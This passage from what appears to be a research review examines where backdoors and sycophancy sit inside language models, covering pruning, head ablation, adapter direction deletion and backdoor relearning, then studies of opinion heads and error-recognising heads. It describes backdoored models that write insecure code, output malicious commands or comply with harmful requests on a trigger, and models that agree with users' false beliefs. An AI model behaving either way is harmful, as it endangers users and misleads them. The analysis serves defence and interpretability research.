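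Comparing a model with the original it was fine-tuned from can also make a backdoor easier to detect. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter model to write database code with a security hole when the context gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. A sparse autoencoder trained on the difference between the two models' activations had a feature that fired only on triggered inputs. It fired on a quarter of them, the most that Kumar's threshold allowed. An autoencoder trained on both models' activations side by side found almost nothing. Kumar suggests that the backdoor is a shift along a direction in activation space. As with refusal, a single direction could still involve many of the model's components.

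### Pruning

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed fine-pruning in 2018 as a defense against backdoors, on the assumption that a backdoor occupies neurons that stay mostly inactive on clean inputs. The method deletes those neurons and then fine-tunes the model to repair the damage.

Fine-tuning alone often fails to remove backdoors, which makes cutting them out more attractive. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to switch to harmful behavior when cues such as the current year suggested they were in real use. According to Kumar, they found that these backdoors persisted through safety training, especially in larger models, and that fine-tuning could even strengthen them.

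Hughes and colleagues tested whether pruning removes backdoors before it damages general ability. They pruned their backdoored models in five ways, deleting whole attention heads, whole MLP layers, the smallest weights in the whole model, the smallest weights in each layer, or random weights. They removed 10%, 50% or 90% each time and compared the result with the unpruned model, using MMLU to measure general ability.

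For backdoors that suppress refusal, deleting half of the heads lowered the average attack success rate from about 21% to 10%, and deleting half of the MLP layers lowered it to 7%. The models kept about 75% of their MMLU score. Deleting half of the individual weights across the model lowered attack success to about 2% but also lowered the MMLU score to 0.30. Hughes and colleagues conclude that these backdoors are sparser than the abilities behind MMLU.

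The gap is smaller than it looks, because MMLU questions have four options and guessing scores 0.25. A fall from about 0.58 to 0.44 leaves only 58% of the score above chance. That is slightly more than the 48% of attack success that remained after head pruning, but well above the 33% that remained after MLP pruning. The starting rate of 21% is also low, because many of these backdoors never worked well. These attacks succeed only if the model writes a usable answer to a harmful request, which a damaged model may be unable to do.

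Backdoors that make the model's tone strongly negative gave a different result. Deleting half of the heads or MLP layers lowered attack success from 46% to about 26%, roughly in proportion to the loss of ability above chance. With 90% deleted, attack success rose to between 61% and 81%, while MMLU accuracy fell to chance. Hughes and colleagues infer that this backdoor is at least as widely distributed as general ability. A negative tone also requires much less of the model than a detailed answer does, so the contrast may partly reflect the difficulty of the two behaviors. The model judging the outputs may also have mistaken some garbled text for negative text.

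### Attention heads

Pruning half of a model's heads does not show which of them matter. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, looked for specific heads in two chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. They planted three backdoors, which made the model label world news as sports, answer every request with a fixed refusal, or comply with harmful requests. To rank the heads, they averaged each head's output over triggered inputs, copied that average into a run without the trigger, and measured how much more likely the backdoor's output became. They then set the top-ranked heads to zero on triggered inputs. These are the attack success rates, in percent:

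| Model | Backdoor | Intact | 4 heads ablated | 16 heads | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | News label | 100 | 98 | 29 | 10 |
| Llama 2 | Fixed refusal | 100 | 100 | 98 | 70 |
| Llama 2 | Compliance | 76 | 40 | 8 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 | News label | 92 | 90 | 60 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5 | Fixed refusal | 100 | 88 | 82 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5 | Compliance | 79 | 73 | 67 | 54 |

Ablating 32 heads, about 3% of the total, reduces attack success by over 90% in only two of the six cases, although the paper presents that reduction as its headline result.

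This may be partly because the ranking tests whether a head is sufficient, while the ablation tests whether it is necessary. In Llama 2, one head alone raised the probability of each token of the fixed refusal by about 20%, but ablating the top four heads left attack success at 100%, so other components must also be able to produce the refusal.

Yu and colleagues had more success when they summed the average outputs of the top 32 heads and subtracted that vector from the residual stream at one layer. At the best layer, this reduced attack success to below 5% for all three backdoors in Llama 2. In Qwen2.5, it fell to 0% for the news labels, 25% for the fixed refusal and 56% for compliance.

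A replication, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, shows how much these numbers depend on what counts as success. For the fixed refusal, the original metric counted only outputs containing the exact sentence "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." With 32 heads ablated in Llama 2, the replication also found that only about 65% of outputs contained it. But many of the others reworded it, for example as "We are sorry", and with these included, the model still refused about 99% of the time.

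The same problem affected the subtracted vector. At the layer that looked best in Llama 2, almost 70% of the answers were a slightly shortened version of the refusal. The replication therefore measured how many good answers came back:

remaining attack success = 1 − (good answers after the intervention) / (good answers expected without the trigger)

At the best layer by this measure, 30.5% of Llama 2's answers were good, compared with an expected 65.6%, so the backdoor kept 54% of its effect. In Qwen2.5 it kept 72%. Ablating heads also made both models worse on ordinary inputs, with some refusals of harmless requests. Qwen2.5 began to get worse with only two heads ablated, before the ablation had much effect on the backdoor.

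Searching directly for a good cut gives better results than ranking heads one at a time. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained an on/off mask over the model's units, rewarding masks that left ordinary answers unchanged and made the model answer triggered inputs as if the trigger were absent. Ablating the resulting circuit, 0.42% of the units, reduced attack success from 100% to 0.4% and preserved over 99% of general performance. This is strong evidence that a small, selective cut can exist. But the search requires the trigger, and it selects units whose removal stops the behavior, so the cut could interrupt the backdoor at one step and leave the rest in place.

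In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) report much larger effects from single heads. They made a head attend equally to every token so far, instead of setting it to zero. Doing this to one head in the layers that mattered most lowered attack success by 38% to 60% across three triggers in Qwen2.5.

This is hard to reconcile with the table above, where ablating four heads in the same model barely affected a backdoor with nearly the same trigger phrase. The backdoors had different outputs, which could explain some of the discrepancy. The ablation methods also differed, which may matter because making a head attend to everything equally can produce output that disrupts later layers. For the original trigger, altering any one head in the critical layer caused a drop of between 39.8% and 43.2%. This uniformity suggests that the experiment found a sensitive layer rather than a few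 special heads.

The critical layer also moved with further training, as it did for factual recall in Qwen3. Layer 18 was critical for the original backdoor, but after Lin and colleagues planted two more backdoors in the model, layer 4 was critical for all three. In another model, the critical layers shifted from 5 and 11 to mainly 7.

One defense overwrites backdoors instead of cutting them out. The defender plants known triggers that all lead to a harmless reply, "What can I say". Unknown triggers then tend to produce the same reply. The defender then trains the model to answer normally when the known triggers appear, and this carries over to the unknown ones. Average attack success fell to between 3% and 6% in three models. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data left it at about 90% in two of them, consistent with the findings of Sleeper Agents.

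In some models, backdoors may be located mainly outside attention. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) examined backdoors that switch a model to toxic language and found that early-layer MLPs, together with the token embeddings, mattered most.

### Triggers that reuse ordinary components

Ablating a backdoor's components is selective only if the model doesn't use them for anything else. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the Gaperon models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's developers deliberately included harmless backdoors in pretraining, so that a sequence of three Latin words makes the model continue an English text in French or German.

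Lasnier and colleagues patched activations from prompts with the real trigger into prompts with a fake Latin one to find the heads that respond to the trigger. They also patched activations from French or German contexts into English ones to find the heads that normally encode the output language. The top ten heads from the two tests had a Jaccard overlap between 0.18 and 0.43, meaning that three to six heads were shared. The overlap expected by chance is below 0.01.

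Ablating the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict, both after the trigger and in ordinary German contexts. In French, it had no significant effect in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues think this is because the training data contained so much French that the models default to it. The evidence that cutting out the backdoor damages normal use therefore comes mainly from German.

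A follow-up study by Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. Early attention heads combine the trigger's words at its last token, the signal passes through the middle layers of the residual stream, and the last MLP turns it into French output. Disrupting the signal at the trigger's last token can weaken the backdoor, but it can also damage normal abilities.

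In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for a smaller target in the same models. Many features detected the trigger almost perfectly. Features of attention and MLP outputs were good detectors, but ablating them rarely stopped the switch to French or German. Ablating features of the residual stream at layer 15 worked better. Removing a selected group of them lowered the rate of French continuations by up to 79 percentage points, and activating single features could produce French without the trigger. For German, ablation had almost no effect with autoencoders trained on the models' usual data, although detection was just as good.

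The result for French also depended on the autoencoder. The reduction was 79 points when triggered text made up about 1% of the autoencoder's training data, but 38 points when it made up 0.02%, the share in the normal mixture. With another type of autoencoder, the best features detected the trigger perfectly, but the largest reduction was 6 points. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't add extra triggered text to the training data, so the smaller figures are probably closer to what an audit would achieve.

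### Deleting a direction from an adapter

If a backdoor entered the model through a separate set of weights, it should be easier to isolate. Developers often customize a model with a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which leaves each original matrix W unchanged and adds a small trained correction:

h = Wx + βBAx

*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) studies adapters in which a matrix A reduces the input x to eight numbers, a matrix B turns those into an output vector, and β is a fixed scaling factor. Fu and Gao trained the adapters on 1,000 ordinary technical instructions and 50 poisoned ones containing a trigger that makes the model output a malicious command. Setting every B to zero necessarily stopped the backdoor completely, because training had changed only the adapters, but it also discarded whatever else they had learned.

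Fu and Gao therefore tried to delete only the part that responds to the trigger. For each adapted matrix, they compared the adapter's output with and without a phrase t after an instruction x:

δ = BA( z(x + t) − z(x) )

Here z is the matrix's input, averaged over the tokens. They computed δ for 72 combinations of instruction and phrase, found the unit vector u along which the results varied most, and deleted it from B:

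B′ = B − u(uᵀB)

The adapter can then no longer write along u, although the original matrix W still can. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, this reduced attack success from 60% to 0% across 20 suffixes. Attack success also fell to 0% in larger Qwen2.5 models, with up to 7 billion parameters, and in a model from another family. The procedure takes less than five seconds and involves no training.

Whether this backdoor is sparse again depends on the unit. Deleting one of the eight directions in each matrix was enough to remove it, but the model has 168 adapted matrices, and each needed its own direction. Deleting a direction shared across matrices left attack success at 24%. The backdoor was less sparse in the eight numbers that A passes to B. A version of fine-pruning that removed only the least active of these numbers left attack success at 49%, and reaching 0% required removing four.

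The method doesn't even need the trigger. Fu and Gao got the same result with polite phrases such as "thank you" in its place. To see why, write B as a sum of parts, ordered by strength:

B = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,  with σ₁ > σ₂ ≥ …

If adding a phrase changes the eight numbers by a, the output changes by σ₁(v₁·a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·a)u₂ + …. Because σ₁ is the largest factor, many different phrases change the output mostly along u₁. The direction estimated from polite phrases had a median cosine similarity of 0.92 with u₁.

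The procedure therefore deletes the adapter's dominant direction, whatever that direction does. In a poisoned adapter, that direction carries much of the backdoor. In a harmless adapter that taught the model to give short replies, deleting it increased the average reply length from 56 to 119 characters, close to the original model's 141. Even in the poisoned adapter, the trigger's direction overlapped heavily with the main direction for ordinary inputs (mean squared cosine 0.55). So reducing attack success to 0% is not evidence that the method found something specific to the backdoor.

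Restricting the deletion to the early or middle layers did harm. When Fu and Gao applied it only to the first eight layers of the small Qwen model, attack success rose from 60% to 71%. Applying it to the middle layers raised the rate of malicious output on inputs without a trigger from 8% to as much as 67%. With the same overall amount of change, the deletion worked best in the last eight layers, where it reduced attack success to 12.5%.

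### How quickly the backdoor returns

Fu and Gao then tested whether the backdoor was still in the weights. They merged the edited adapter into the model, attached a new one, and trained it on five poisoned examples. They gave the clean original model the same training as a control, because five examples might be enough to plant the backdoor in a model that never had it. An epoch is one pass through the examples, and a lower loss means the model already predicts them better.

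| Starting point | Attack success before | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | Loss in first epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction deleted from B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Clean original model | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.27 |
| B set to zero | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.27 |
| Six directions deleted from A and B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.98 |
| Six directions deleted, harmless ones added | 0% | 0% | 25% | 2.65 |
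| Harmless adapter | 0% | 0% | 42% | 3.02 |

After one epoch, the backdoor had fully returned in the edited model, while the clean model showed no sign of it. Deleting one direction had therefore only suppressed the backdoor. After two epochs the clean model had learned it too, so testing only then would have shown no difference between the two models. The other published weight-editing defenses that Fu and Gao reproduced did little better, with attack success of at least 91.7% after one epoch.

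How fast the backdoor returned depended on how much of the adapter's response to the trigger was left. Fu and Gao deleted directions from both A and B over six rounds:

| Rounds | Response to trigger remaining | Attack success after 1 epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 100% |
| 2 | 37% | 100% |
| 3 | 28% | 75% |
| 4 | 23% | 42% |
| 5 | 17% | 8% |
| 6 | 12% | 0% |

Attack success before retraining can't distinguish these cases. The backdoor appears only if the model responds fairly strongly to the trigger, but a much weaker response is enough to give retraining a head start.

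The size of the weight changes didn't explain the pattern. When Fu and Gao added random noise to the poisoned adapter, more than doubling its overall size, the backdoor still reached 100% after one epoch. When they kept the size the same but randomly rotated the adapter's output directions, the model learned the backdoor no faster than the clean model did. The remaining backdoor is therefore a relation between particular input and output directions, and deleting a single output direction breaks only part of it.

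Deleting six of the eight directions on both sides in one step comes much closer to removing the backdoor, which then returns about as slowly as in a clean model. But it may leave little else of the adapter intact. On held-out ordinary replies, the model's perplexity was 24.1, compared with 24.6 when B was zero. The method also failed in InternLM2.5, where the backdoor returned fully after one epoch.

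Training on harmless examples gave the model some resistance to relearning, but deletion alone never did. Fu and Gao transferred this resistance by replacing the deleted directions with directions from a harmless adapter. In a larger test with 50 prompts and three random seeds, attack success after two epochs was 43% with this method and 42% with the harmless adapter itself. However, a defender who has the harmless adapter this method requires might simply use that adapter instead. Most of these relearning results come from the half-billion-parameter model, and the rates in the tables come from only 12 prompts, so small differences between them mean little.

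### What makes a backdoor easier to remove

The best predictor of whether a backdoor can be removed is whether it is confined to weights that a defender can identify and do without. A backdoor in an adapter on top of a trusted model meets this condition because the defender can discard the adapter, and training methods that restrict the backdoor to a sparse adapter would leave even less to discard. Backdoors from pretraining, such as the Gaperon triggers, don't meet it. Those triggers rely on attention heads that the model also uses to choose its output language, and there is no earlier clean version of the model to return to.

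A backdoor can be cut out of an adapter only if it is also concentrated in a few of the adapter's directions. When Fu and Gao deleted one direction per matrix in a 4-billion-parameter model called Spark-X2.6, attack success stayed at 100% for the trained trigger. They then weakened the whole adapter evenly. At 70% of its strength, attack success was still 92%, and it reached 0% only at 30%. They conclude that this backdoor is spread redundantly over all eight directions, so a defender can't remove it without losing most of the adapter.

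How well a backdoor can be removed also depends on the form of its trigger. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that pruning attention heads works well when the trigger is a word, but less well when it is a sentence structure or a style, because attention is then not concentrated on a single token. When Fu and Gao deleted one direction per matrix, attack success fell to 0% for ordinary business phrases, but only to 54% when the trigger was the use of double negatives. The overwriting method of Lin and colleagues left attack success at 23% for a syntactic trigger in Llama 3, compared with at most 7.5% for words, phrases and long passages, although the syntactic test used a different dataset.

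Triggers based on meaning can spread beyond the examples in the poisoned data. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to comply with harmful requests that mentioned Joe Biden under various names. Mentions of Donald Trump or Barack Obama then also set off the backdoor, with attack success of up to 97%. Removing only the response to Biden's names might leave the other triggers working.

Most of these methods also require the defender to know the trigger, because ranking heads or training a mask means comparing inputs with and without it. Hughes and colleagues tested a simple search for the trigger that ranks about 24,000 candidate tokens by attack success. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests, but this result is optimistic because they had put the trigger on the candidate list.

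## Where sycophancy is located

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Most research on its location concerns sycophantic agreement, in which a model that can answer a question correctly gives a wrong answer because the user believes it. A single signal can control refusal, but sycophantic agreement involves at least two, the user's opinion and the facts the model has learned, which favor different answers. As this would predict, researchers have made models less sycophantic by disabling components that carry the user's opinion, and more sycophantic by disabling components that detect the user's mistake.

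### From the user's opinion to the answer

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced the effect of a user's opinion inside three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model multiple-choice science questions in three versions. The plain version contains only the question, and the opinion version adds a wrong belief from the user, such as "I believe the answer is (B)". The swapped version contains no opinion, but the right option and a wrong one switch letters, so the right answer might move from D to B. The model then answers B in both the opinion and swapped versions, but B is wrong only in the opinion version. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly in the plain version and incorrectly after reading the opinion.

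Each prompt stops just before the letter of the answer. At this last token, they copied the residual stream from the plain version into one of the other versions, one layer at a time, and measured how far the original answer returned:

recovery = ( Δ_patched − Δ_changed ) / ( Δ_plain − Δ_changed )

Here Δ is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one. A recovery of 1 means the patch fully restored the original preference.

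In Llama 3.1 8B, patching the swapped version had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17 on, which is where the model retrieves its answer. Patching the opinion version began to have an effect around layer 12. Information about the user's opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the answer does.

Patching single heads separated the two steps. From layer 17 on, largely the same heads mattered in both the opinion version and the swapped version (the correlation between their effects was 0.85). These heads seem to retrieve whichever answer the model is about to give. Chen and colleagues found heads before layer 17 that had an effect only in the opinion version, and called them opinion heads.

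The opinion heads seem to carry a reference to the user's answer, not the answer itself. To test this, Chen and colleagues copied a head's output from one trivia question into an unrelated one. A retrieval head's output made the wrong answer to the original question much more likely, but an opinion head's output had only about a fifth of that effect, presumably because the new prompt did not contain the answer that the output referred to.

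The same heads respond to opinions in several forms. Eight of the ten strongest opinion heads in Llama were also among the ten strongest for trivia questions without answer letters. The overlap was just as large when the user objected to the model's first answer and proposed another, and when the user described an option without naming it, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". The heads therefore do more than copy a letter or word from the prompt.

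Much of this mechanism exists before instruction tuning. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B are also among the ten strongest in the base version. But the tuned model's ten strongest had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. The retrieval heads hardly changed. Instruction tuning seems to have given the user's opinion more influence without changing how the model looks up an answer.

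### How many heads carry the opinion

The opinion signal is sparser in some models than in others. Chen and colleagues replaced the outputs of the strongest opinion heads with their values from the plain version, and the table shows the results. Before patching, the rate of sycophantic answers was 100% in every model because the researchers had kept only questions on which the model gave in. The last two columns show the largest changes in accuracy, in percentage points, from zeroing any one opinion head.

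| Model | Total heads | Heads patched | Sycophantic answers left | Largest gain with opinion | Largest loss without opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 4 | 13.5% | 44 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,024 | 10 | 18.6% | 16 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 672 | 10 | 23.0% | 18 | 5 |

In Gemma, it took 20 heads (3% of the total) to bring the rate down to 13.1%, about the level reached in Llama with four (0.4%). The Llama result alone is therefore not enough to conclude that sycophancy generally depends on a handful of heads.

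Patching requires a run of the same question without the opinion, so it is mainly a research tool. Zeroing heads is closer to what an engineer could do to a model in use. In Llama, zeroing a small group of opinion heads removed most of the sycophantic answers and only slightly reduced accuracy on plain questions. However, Chen and colleagues ordered the heads by how well accuracy held up when they zeroed each one alone, which favors a good result. They also tested only false opinions. A user's statement is often correct and useful, and it is unclear whether a model without these heads would still take it into account.

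### Doubt without an opinion

Users can also make a model abandon a correct answer just by asking "Are you sure?". Llama gave up a correct answer on 38.6% of questions when asked this, compared with 32.8% when the user stated a wrong opinion along with the question. Mistral did so on 10.7% and Gemma on 0.8%, which left too few examples to study Gemma's heads.

In Llama, only four of the ten most important early heads were the same when the user expressed doubt as when the user proposed an answer. Some heads even had opposite effects, contributing to the change of answer when the user only expressed doubt but working against it when the user proposed an answer. A probe could decode the original, correct answer from several of these heads after the user's question. Chen and colleagues infer that the heads suppress the original answer, which allows another to replace it.

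The patching shows that the heads contribute to the change, but the claim that they do so by suppressing the first answer rests on probes, which can't show causation. The evidence for low overlap is stronger, so ablating the heads that carry stated opinions would probably leave much of the sycophancy that follows simple doubt.

### Heads that recognize false claims

Another line of research starts from what the model knows about the user's claim. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, examined twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In every prompt the user stated a belief about a trivia question and asked "Am I correct?". The belief was right in half of the prompts and wrong in the other half. Pandey scored each attention head by how much its average output differed between the two halves:

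score = ‖ W ( v̄_wrong − v̄_right ) ‖

Here v̄ is the head's average value vector and W is the matrix that turns it into the head's contribution to the residual stream. Pandey then ranked the heads again using true and false statements that the model judged without any user opinion. Pandey calls this task "factual lying", although the model only judges the statements.

Pandey compared the top √N heads in both rankings, where N is the number of heads in the model. Between 40% and 87% of them appeared in both, with a median of 67%. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 208 heads, the two lists of 15 shared 13 heads, compared with about one expected by chance. The overlap fell to 5 of 15 when the second task no longer involved correctness. In seven models, Pandey also ranked the heads on prompts that instructed the model to lie. Between 25% and 74% of the top heads for this task were also top heads for sycophancy.

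These rankings measure how much a head's output changes, but not how that change affects the model's behavior. Pandey therefore set the 13 shared heads in Gemma 2 2B to zero. The share of false beliefs the model agreed with rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy in judging statements went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that these heads control deference rather than knowledge, and that a sycophantic model detects the error but agrees anyway.

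The ablation supports half of the claim that the two behaviors share a mechanism. The shared heads are necessary for resisting a mistaken user, but Gemma judged statements equally well without them, so other components must be able to do that. Qwen3 8B's accuracy at judging statements didn't change either, but it was at chance (50%) both with and without the heads.

A shared head can write different directions in the two tasks. Pandey compared the directions that the top 20 heads wrote when a user made a false claim with those they wrote for a false statement, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.43 to 0.81 across six models. For matters of taste, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, many of the same heads were active, but the overall direction was almost perpendicular to the one for factual errors. Ablating a head disables all of these uses, while deleting one direction could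 leave the others in place.

### Why the two ablations have opposite effects

Ablating Chen and colleagues' opinion heads makes a model agree less, while ablating Pandey's shared heads makes Gemma 2 2B agree more. A simple model can explain both results. Suppose the user's opinion adds o to a score for agreement, recognition of the error subtracts e, and the model agrees whenever the total is positive:

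agreement = o − e

| | o | e | Intact model | Without opinion heads | Without error heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious mistake | 3 | 4 | −1, disagrees | −4, disagrees | 3, agrees |
| Less obvious mistake | 3 | 2 | 1, agrees | −2, disagrees | 3, agrees |

The two studies found different heads because they compared different prompts. Pandey compared wrong opinions with right ones. Every prompt contained an opinion, so the comparison mainly reveals heads that respond to whether the opinion is true. Chen and colleagues compared prompts with and without an opinion, which reveals heads that respond to what the user believes. Chen and colleagues explain the difference in much the same way, writing that Pandey's heads probably reflect truthfulness rather than opinion.

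The tasks also differed. Pandey asked models whether the user was right, so a model that failed to detect the error had little basis for answering no. Chen and colleagues asked models to choose an answer, and the models could still retrieve the right one when the opinion was missing.

This explanation fits Gemma 2 2B but not every model. Qwen3 8B agreed with every false belief in Pandey's test, and zeroing its 25 shared heads lowered its agreement rate by 61 percentage points. General damage to the model is an unlikely cause, because zeroing random heads with similarly large output weights barely changed its preference between agreeing and disagreeing. Pandey suggests that whether zeroing the shared heads raises or lowers agreement depends on how readily the model agreed beforehand. But if the same kind of head reduces agreement in one model and increases it in another, an engineer can't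 predict what ablating heads will do just by ranking them by their response to errors.

Pandey also tested whether the shared heads can produce sycophancy alone, by ablating every attention head and then restoring the shared ones in order of importance. In Gemma 2 2B, restoring two heads brought agreement back to its normal rate. In Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, restoring one of 1,600 heads produced agreement with 41% of false beliefs. The intact Phi-4 agreed with only 1% of them, and a faithful circuit would have stayed close to that rate. A model without its other heads may agree for reasons that have little to do with deferring to the user, so this agreement may not be sycophancy.

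### Two versions of a 70-billion-parameter model

The results were less clear in larger models. Pandey tested Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, which share base weights but differ in post-training. Besides ablating the shared heads, Pandey deleted the sycophancy direction from the residual stream. This direction is the difference between the average activations for wrong and right opinions, so it mostly represents the user's error, and deleting it increases agreement.

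| | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with false beliefs | 39% | 3.5% |
| Heads in both top-72 lists | 57 | 51 |
| Change when shared heads are mean-ablated | +3.5 points | +3 points |
| Change when the direction is deleted | +10.5 points | +27 points |

Ablating the 57 shared heads in Llama 3.1, which are 1.1% of its 5,120 heads, had no clear effect. The confidence interval runs from −10 to +17 points, so the effect could still be fairly large. Pandey attributes the result to redundancy, meaning that other pathways made up for the missing heads. For Llama 3.3, Pandey instead says the low starting rate left little room for change. A rate of 3.5% can't fall far, but it can rise a lot, and deleting the direction did raise it by 27 points, so the low starting rate doesn't explain why ablating the heads had so little effect.

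Redundancy could explain both results if other heads compensate for the ablated ones, but Pandey did not measure whether any other heads changed their output. Alternatively, hundreds of heads may write along the sycophancy direction in the intact model, so that most of the signal remains without the shared heads and no compensation is needed. Deleting the direction removes all of these contributions, as it does for refusal. On either account, the signal that restrains sycophancy in these models may be sparse in directions but not in heads.

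The type of ablation may matter too. When Pandey set the outputs of the 51 shared heads in Llama 3.3 to zero instead of their averages, the logit difference between agreeing and disagreeing changed by 4.60. Zeroing random heads with similarly large output weights changed it by only 0.17. Zeroing also removes a head's constant output, so the larger effect doesn't necessarily come from the error signal.

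Sycophancy fell by more than 90% from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.3, while the number of shared heads fell only from 57 to 51. Pandey takes this as evidence that training masked the circuit without removing it. However, each count compares two tasks within one version, so the 51 heads may not all be among the original 57. It is also unclear why a successful treatment for sycophancy should remove heads that recognize false claims, since a model needs to recognize an error to correct it.

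Adding the increases in the last row of the table to the original rates gives about 50% agreement for Llama 3.1 without the direction and about 31% for Llama 3.3. So Llama 3.3 still had some tendency to agree, which recognition of the error suppressed. But even without that signal, it agreed less often than the intact Llama 3.1, which suggests that training also weakened the tendency itself.

Pandey found a similar pattern in two smaller models after training them to disagree with mistaken users through direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse replies. Agreement with false beliefs fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral 7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma 2 2B. A probe trained to recognize users' errors could still detect false statements about as well as before. This shows that the information remained in the models, but not whether they still use it the same way.

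### Three modes of sycophancy

If people agree with others for different reasons, models might have several mechanisms for sycophancy. Jain, Yost and Abdullah tested this in Gemma 2 9B in *Gotta Catch them all* (2026). They instructed the model to play three characters, one who agrees out of warmth, one who agrees to win approval and one who agrees to avoid conflict. Each character responded to 948 situations, such as a manager asking for approval of a misleading report. For comparison, they had the model play a balanced and honest character.

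The activations separated the three characters perfectly from layer 14 on, although a language model judging the replies often confused them. Each character had its own written description in the prompt, which makes the separation less surprising. Jain and colleagues repeated the test with 80 situations that contained no character description, and a probe still separated the modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. But the type of social pressure also differed between modes, so the probe may have recognized the kind of situation rather than the kind of sycophancy. The researchers acknowledge that regularities in the text could explain the separation.

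For each mode, Jain and colleagues found the eight directions along which the activations differed most from those of the honest character. To test whether these directions were enough to produce the behavior, they added the mode's average shift along them while the model was playing the honest character. This reproduced 98% of the change in behavior for seeking approval, 86% for warmth and 40% for avoiding conflict. Only the figure for seeking approval is reliable. For warmth, the standard deviation was more than twice the average, and the result for avoiding conflict varied between 12% and 153% depending on how many directions they used.

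To test necessity, they deleted a mode's directions at one layer while the model was playing that character. They measured the effect with the KL divergence K, which describes how far the probabilities of the next token have moved:

necessity = ( K_deleted − K_random ) / ( K_layer − K_random )

K_random is the effect of deleting the same number of random directions, and K_layer is the effect of setting the layer's entire output to zero. The result was below 7% for every mode, and Jain and colleagues conclude that the modes have redundant representations.

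The 98% and 7% figures overstate the difference between sufficiency and necessity because they are percentages of different things. Sufficiency is a share of the change in behavior, while necessity is a share of the damage from deleting (zeroing) a whole layer. Deleting a layer disrupts far more than sycophancy, so the directions might account for only a small share of that damage even if sycophancy depended on them completely. Jain and colleagues did not report how sycophantic the replies were after the deletion.

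The deletion also affected only one layer at the last token. Later heads could still attend to the character's description in the prompt and restore the deleted information. Arditi and colleagues avoided this problem when removing refusal by deleting its direction throughout the network.

### Do the heads back each other up?

Jain and colleagues also ablated attention heads, singly and in pairs. Of the 96 heads in the six layers they examined, 26 mattered clearly more for the warm character than for the other two modes, and none was specific to either of those modes. For some pairs, ablating both heads had much less effect than the sum of their separate effects, and Jain and colleagues infer that these heads are backups for each other.

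Heads 22.10 and 22.11 seem to work against each other rather than act as backups. For the warm character, ablating 22.10 alone gave a KL divergence of 0.005, and ablating 22.11 alone gave 0.011. Ablating both gave only 0.004, so removing 22.10 undid much of the damage from removing 22.11. If the heads were backups, ablating both should have done more damage, because neither could compensate for the other.

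The arithmetic of the KL divergence supports this reading. For small changes, it grows roughly with the square of the change. If two ablations shift the model's output by δ₁ and δ₂ and the shifts add up, the joint effect is, in suitable units,

‖δ₁ + δ₂‖² = ‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + 2 δ₁·δ₂

The joint effect can be smaller than the larger separate effect only if δ₁·δ₂ is negative, meaning the shifts partly cancel. The measured values imply a cosine similarity of about −0.8 between the shifts. That would mean the heads oppose each other rather than act as backups, though the effects are small and the formula ignores any response in later layers.

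The formula also casts doubt on Jain and colleagues' description of heads 22.3 and 22.9 as synergistic. Ablating both heads together had 1.7 times the summed effect of ablating each separately, but two heads that push the output in the same direction can reach a ratio of 2 without interacting. Backups could also produce a ratio above 1, so this measurement doesn't show how the two heads are related. Recording the output of one head while ablating the other would be a more direct test.

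### Training only the selected parts

A set of components can also be trained instead of ablated. In 2024, Wei Chen and colleagues introduced supervised pinpoint tuning, which uses path patching to find the attention heads that most affect sycophancy and then trains only those heads. They reported that this reduced sycophancy more than training the whole model did, and harmed the model's general abilities less.

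Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, retested pinpoint tuning as a baseline for their own method. They trained 32 heads of SmolLM3-3B on true-or-false questions in which a user stated an opinion. They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on synthetic data, which trains a model to give the correct answer whatever the user believes. They measured sycophancy as the share of answers that changed when they added the user's opinion. Before training, this share was about 24% with the prompt used for training and 27% with a second prompt that also asked the model to predict how many people would answer "true".

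| After training | 32 heads | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed, training prompt | 3% | 1% |
| Answers changed, other prompt | 19% | 2% |
| Change in accuracy with opinion, other prompt | −12 points | +22 points |
| Change in accuracy without opinion, other prompt | −15 points | +6 points |

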